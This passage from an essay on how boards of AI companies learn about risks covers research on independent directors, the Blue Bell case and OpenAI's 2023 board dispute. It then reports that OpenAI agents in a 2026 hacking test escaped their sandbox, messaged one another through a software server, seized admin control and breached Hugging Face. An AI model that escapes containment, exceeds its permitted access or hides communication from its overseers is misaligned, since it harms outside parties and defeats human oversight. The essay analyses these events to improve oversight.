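The office could also damage trust inside the company. Engineers who expect the committee's staff to report every half-formed worry may stop writing them down, which would make real problems harder to find. A careful office would let teams correct ordinary mistakes before reporting them to the directors, but it could not promise to keep a serious danger secret. Some engineers would probably avoid the office anyway, so it would need ways to learn about problems without relying on their goodwill.

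## Information for directors

Even a committee with its own staff can act only on problems it hears about. Outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives, who write the board's papers, suggest the agenda and choose which employees speak at meetings. An executive can hide bad news by leaving it out. Important details can also be lost unintentionally, as when an engineer's ten-page account of a failed test becomes a paragraph for a manager and then one line on a slide. Sometimes the team that finds a problem doesn't tell anyone else, so the executives don't know about it either.

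OpenAI's directors appear to have lacked information for two different reasons. Former directors say that Altman withheld information from the board before they removed him in 2023. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the warning signs seem not to have gone beyond engineers and security staff. Measures to stop a chief executive from withholding information may do little to get such warnings to the board.

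Board independence can make executives more secretive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models a chief executive who gets better advice by telling directors more, but who also gives them more reason to interfere. The chief executive tells a tougher board less, so shareholders in the model can do better with directors who are friendly to management. Friendly directors are a poor solution for a board that may have to stop a dangerous release, so such a board needs sources of information that don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

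### Do outside directors improve a company?

In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black examined whether companies with more independent boards perform better. They measured independence at more than 900 large American companies as the percentage of independent directors on the board minus the percentage of insiders, and compared it with profits, stock returns and other measures over several years. Companies with more independent boards did no better, and there were hints that they did worse.

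Comparisons like this can mislead, because a company in trouble may add independent directors to reassure its investors. Those directors would then seem to have caused problems that began before they joined. Bhagat and Black found that unprofitable companies did tend to make their boards more independent. They tried to correct for this statistically and still found no benefit from independence.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, 2010) handled the problem better. Reforms after Enron required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to bring in outsiders whether or not they were doing badly. The study compared the two groups between 2000 and 2005.

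It also used stock analysts' forecasts to estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand. If many analysts follow a company, agree with one another and predict its earnings accurately, a new director can probably learn about it easily. The extra outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and harmed it at companies that were hard to understand. These effects roughly canceled out, so the average effect was small, which may explain why Bhagat and Black found no effect.

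Later research is more favorable to independent directors. Companies located near many other companies' executives can recruit outside directors more easily. Anzhela Knyazeva, Diana Knyazeva and Ronald Masulis (2013) found that the extra independence this produced raised both company value and operating performance. Their method did not work for the largest companies, which recruit directors nationally, so the result may not apply to a company of OpenAI's size.

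Christopher Armstrong, John Core and Wayne Guay (2014) studied the same kind of rule change as Duchin and his colleagues and found that companies required to add independent directors became more transparent to outsiders. Companies therefore have some choice about how transparent they are, and a board that insists on better information may get it.

These studies measure returns to shareholders, which makes them an uncertain guide to safety. A director who delays a profitable but dangerous model would count as a failure in most of them. They might well also miss a board's success at preventing rare disasters. If a better board halved a 1 percent yearly chance that a company would lose half its value, the average gain would be only 0.25 percent of that value a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary swings in profit.

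The finding that outside directors perform badly where information is hard to get does carry over to AI companies. An outsider can learn a lot about a retailer by reading its accounts and visiting its stores. Nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model without the company's help, and even its engineers may not know what the model can do. If the finding is right, outside directors are likely to perform badly on safety unless the company makes the information easier to get.

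### The ice-cream case

Delaware law requires directors to try to get such information about a company's central risks. The leading case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker. In 2015, listeria in its products caused an outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety.

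According to the complaint, managers had received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014. Board minutes showed no sign that anyone told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had given the directors some favorable information about safety but left out reports that were much less favorable.

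Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals, government inspections and regular board discussions of its operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who had decided the *Oracle* case as a trial judge, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a board-level system for monitoring central risks. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so contamination was about as central a risk as it could face. The court let the lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the complaint's allegations were true, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

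The court also doubted that one director was independent enough to decide fairly whether to sue the chief executive, a member of the family that ran Blue Bell. The director had worked for the company for decades, and the family had helped get a college building named after him.

In 2021, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the lawsuit, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular way to learn about employees' safety complaints. In a 2023 McDonald's case, another judge held that executives have their own duty to report serious warning signs upward.

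OpenAI's directors could answer a similar lawsuit more easily than Blue Bell's directors could, because they have a safety committee that meets and sometimes asks for delays. The law requires an honest effort to oversee the company, so a board can meet its duty even if its oversight system fails. Courts have been more willing to find a breach when a board ignored a legal requirement than when it ignored a business risk. New AI safety laws may therefore strengthen this duty at AI companies by turning some safety risks into legal ones.

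### What the board did not hear before November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a 2024 interview that nobody had told the board beforehand: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as executives, so in effect she was claiming that the executives on the board did not tell the other directors.

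The launch of ChatGPT may not have seemed important to OpenAI's executives. The company called it a "research preview" and based it on a type of model that had finished training months earlier. Few people expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. This is a fair excuse for the executives, but it also shows the weakness of letting them decide what is important enough to report.

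Toner's complaint about safety was more serious. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left the directors with almost no way to know how well those processes worked.

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two cases in which executives gave OpenAI's board inaccurate or incomplete information. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. An outside director heard about this from an employee in passing, after a long board meeting at which no executive had mentioned it.

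OpenAI rejected Toner's version of events. Bret Taylor said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and he cited the WilmerHale review, which had concluded that worries about product safety did not cause Altman's removal. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. The review's conclusion doesn't settle whether her version is accurate, because it concerns the directors' reasons for removing him. A board can lose trust in a chief executive over inaccurate statements about safety without believing that any product is dangerous.

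The accounts suggest that the directors could find out the truth by asking for documents, but only if they knew what to ask for. Their ignorance of the chief executive's personal finances was part of the same problem.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of their hacking skills, and had no permission to use the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply them with software. The timeline below comes from the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August 2026.

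| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory and scanned the research network | Security staff traced the scanning to the test and found the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
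| 4–6 July | Crashed Artifactory | Security staff found the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the system |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Security staff stopped the test, then linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or understand its importance. But on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month before that, about six weeks before the attack.

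OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded faster to some of these early signals, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because models often find unintended ways to pass tests and a security team may see many alerts a week that come to nothing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the decision of 27 June to on-call staff, who may have lacked the authority or the wider knowledge to treat the problem as more than a technical fault. The restart is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of one of its own systems.

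It is not public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this before the breach. Not For Private Gain raised the question in September and asked OpenAI to explain how it had kept the committee informed. The coalition also quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

The committee appears in OpenAI's account only after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said the committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. These statements don't show whether the committee knew about the earlier incidents or heard nothing until 20 July.

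Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins after all the early warnings. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the researchers did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behavior or review how the company had investigated it.

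Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September and asked for documents on how it handled rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The deadline was 1 October, but no answers appear to have been made public. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions in great detail but includes almost nothing about what the directors knew.

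OpenAI now plans to write down which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, including attempts to escape a test environment and unauthorized communication between agents. It also plans to specify who can approve a restart. If the rule for escape attempts had existed in May, the first internet access should have triggered it. But the published plan doesn't specify which incidents staff must report to the committee. OpenAI could add a short rule requiring staff to tell the committee within 24 hours when a model gains forbidden internet access or takes over a company system, and to wait for the committee's answer before restarting the test.

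### The chair's right to attend and receive papers

Paragraph 10 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General lets Kolter, as the committee's chair, observe OpenAI Group's board meetings. He must receive the board's regular papers and anything else it gets about AI safety and security. This stops executives from telling the company's directors about a danger while keeping it from the nonprofit's main safety overseer.

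Paragraph 10 would probably not have helped in either episode. According to Toner, the outside directors received nothing about ChatGPT in 2022, so an observer who got the same papers would have received nothing either. In 2026, Paragraph 10 would have helped only if someone had told the Group's board about the agents, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

An observer also lacks a director's right under Delaware law to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. Kolter is an observer because the memorandum kept him off the Group's board to protect his independence, so he cannot use this right to demand the Group's records. The Foundation can ask for records as a shareholder, and its unpublished contract with the Group may give the committee a faster way to get them.

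The effect of the commitments depends largely on whether the chair asks for more information than he is given. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told Fortune (2025) that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or remain "words on paper".

The memorandum also requires senior members of the Group to be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. The Safety and Security Committee has no such meetings, although the Attorney General could use the others to ask what that committee knew and when.

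### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that AI companies should have internal auditors, as is common at banks and other large companies. These employees check whether the company's controls work, but don't build products or manage risks themselves. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so that no executive can rewrite their findings. Schuett suggests that they could also receive concerns from whistleblowers.

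An internal auditor would have been well placed to catch the false account of GPT-4's approvals. The auditor would only have had to compare a list of new features with the safety panel's records, which requires little technical knowledge. Regular checks of this kind could also have uncovered the test in India. They would not have revealed the plan to launch ChatGPT unless the company had already required executives to tell the board about new products.

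An audit in spring 2026 might have found weaknesses that the agents later exploited. Many of OpenAI's research systems shared one password-like credential for Artifactory, and the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests involved in the attack. An auditor could have reported both to the board before any agent escaped. But auditors usually plan their work months ahead, and only about six weeks passed between the first known escape and the attack. An audit that began in June might not have finished until August.

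Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognize bad practices. This dependence on auditors' judgment is a particular concern in AI because there is no settled standard for containing a model that can discover new security flaws. An auditor could easily confirm that a company had followed its procedures without noticing that the procedures were inadequate.

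### Direct access to employees and test results

Directors can also bypass summaries by reading original test results and speaking to employees without their managers present. The 2022 board learned about the India test this way, but only by luck. If the directors had met privately with the safety staff every month, they might have heard about it earlier, and perhaps about ChatGPT too.

The most useful record for a committee overseeing OpenAI today would be the company's list of open security incidents. Staff opened an incident on 5 July after finding the break-in, two days before the tests resumed. A committee member who saw it could have asked whether anything similar had happened before, and an honest search should have turned up the findings of May and June. The committee could also read the uncondensed advice of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff that assesses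 models and recommends safeguards to executives.

Raw information can be hard to interpret. The incident of 27 June would have appeared in the list as a network scan linked to an approved test, which would have meant little to most directors. Someone with technical knowledge and enough time has to read the list, which is one reason for the committee to have its own staff. Private meetings work only if employees trust that their managers won't find out what they said.

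### Evaluators who report to directors

An outside evaluator who sends findings directly to the committee gives directors a second account of a model, but the evaluator must be free to speak to them. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, has said he took his safety concerns to one of the company's directors. By his account, the director had not yet tried the model, and OpenAI then dropped him from the testing program for discussing his work too freely. OpenAI had a good reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but a rule that stops testers from speaking to a director also shields executives from the board's oversight.

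Evaluators could have told the 2022 board how capable GPT-4 was. They would have been less likely to know about a product launch or a missing approval, since a company can give testers a model without telling them its business plans.

Evaluators hired to examine models before release might also have missed the danger in 2026. The model responsible for most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so they would have had no reason to see it. METR and Redwood arrived only after the attack, and Hawley complained that the two groups could not question the model.

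The pilot program that OpenAI announced in November is broader and covers the company's safeguards and monitoring systems as well as the behavior of its models. Evaluators working inside the company in May could have noticed that the monitors were not running on some tests. The committee could make the program a source of information for directors by asking to receive the evaluators' findings at the same time as executives, and a list of everything OpenAI had refused to show the evaluators.

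### California's reporting channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously within the company. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

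This is the only remedy here that requires a company to send employees' warnings to its directors whether or not an executive considers them important. It also partly fills the gap that the Boeing case exposed. At OpenAI, the reports should reach the Group's directors, and under paragraph 10 Kolter should then receive them too.

The law did not exist in 2022, and even if it had, it would not have required anyone to report the launch of ChatGPT. It covers violations of the act and dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot no more capable than existing models would not have qualified. A false statement to the board about a safety approval might not have qualified either, unless the employee believed the feature itself was that dangerous.

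The reporting channel could have warned directors before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but only with lucky timing. If a member of the team that saw the agents reach the internet in late May had filed a report, and OpenAI shared its reports with directors on the last day of each quarter, the directors would have heard on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began. If OpenAI had instead sent its last batch of reports in mid-May, it could have waited until August to send the next.

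Someone would also have had to file the report. The law protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes some of the people who might notice strange behavior in a training run. An employee must also believe in good faith that the danger is specific and substantial. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June evidently did not believe this, so they would have had nothing to report. The channel lets employees report a danger that a manager wants to hide, but only if they recognize the danger when they see the evidence.
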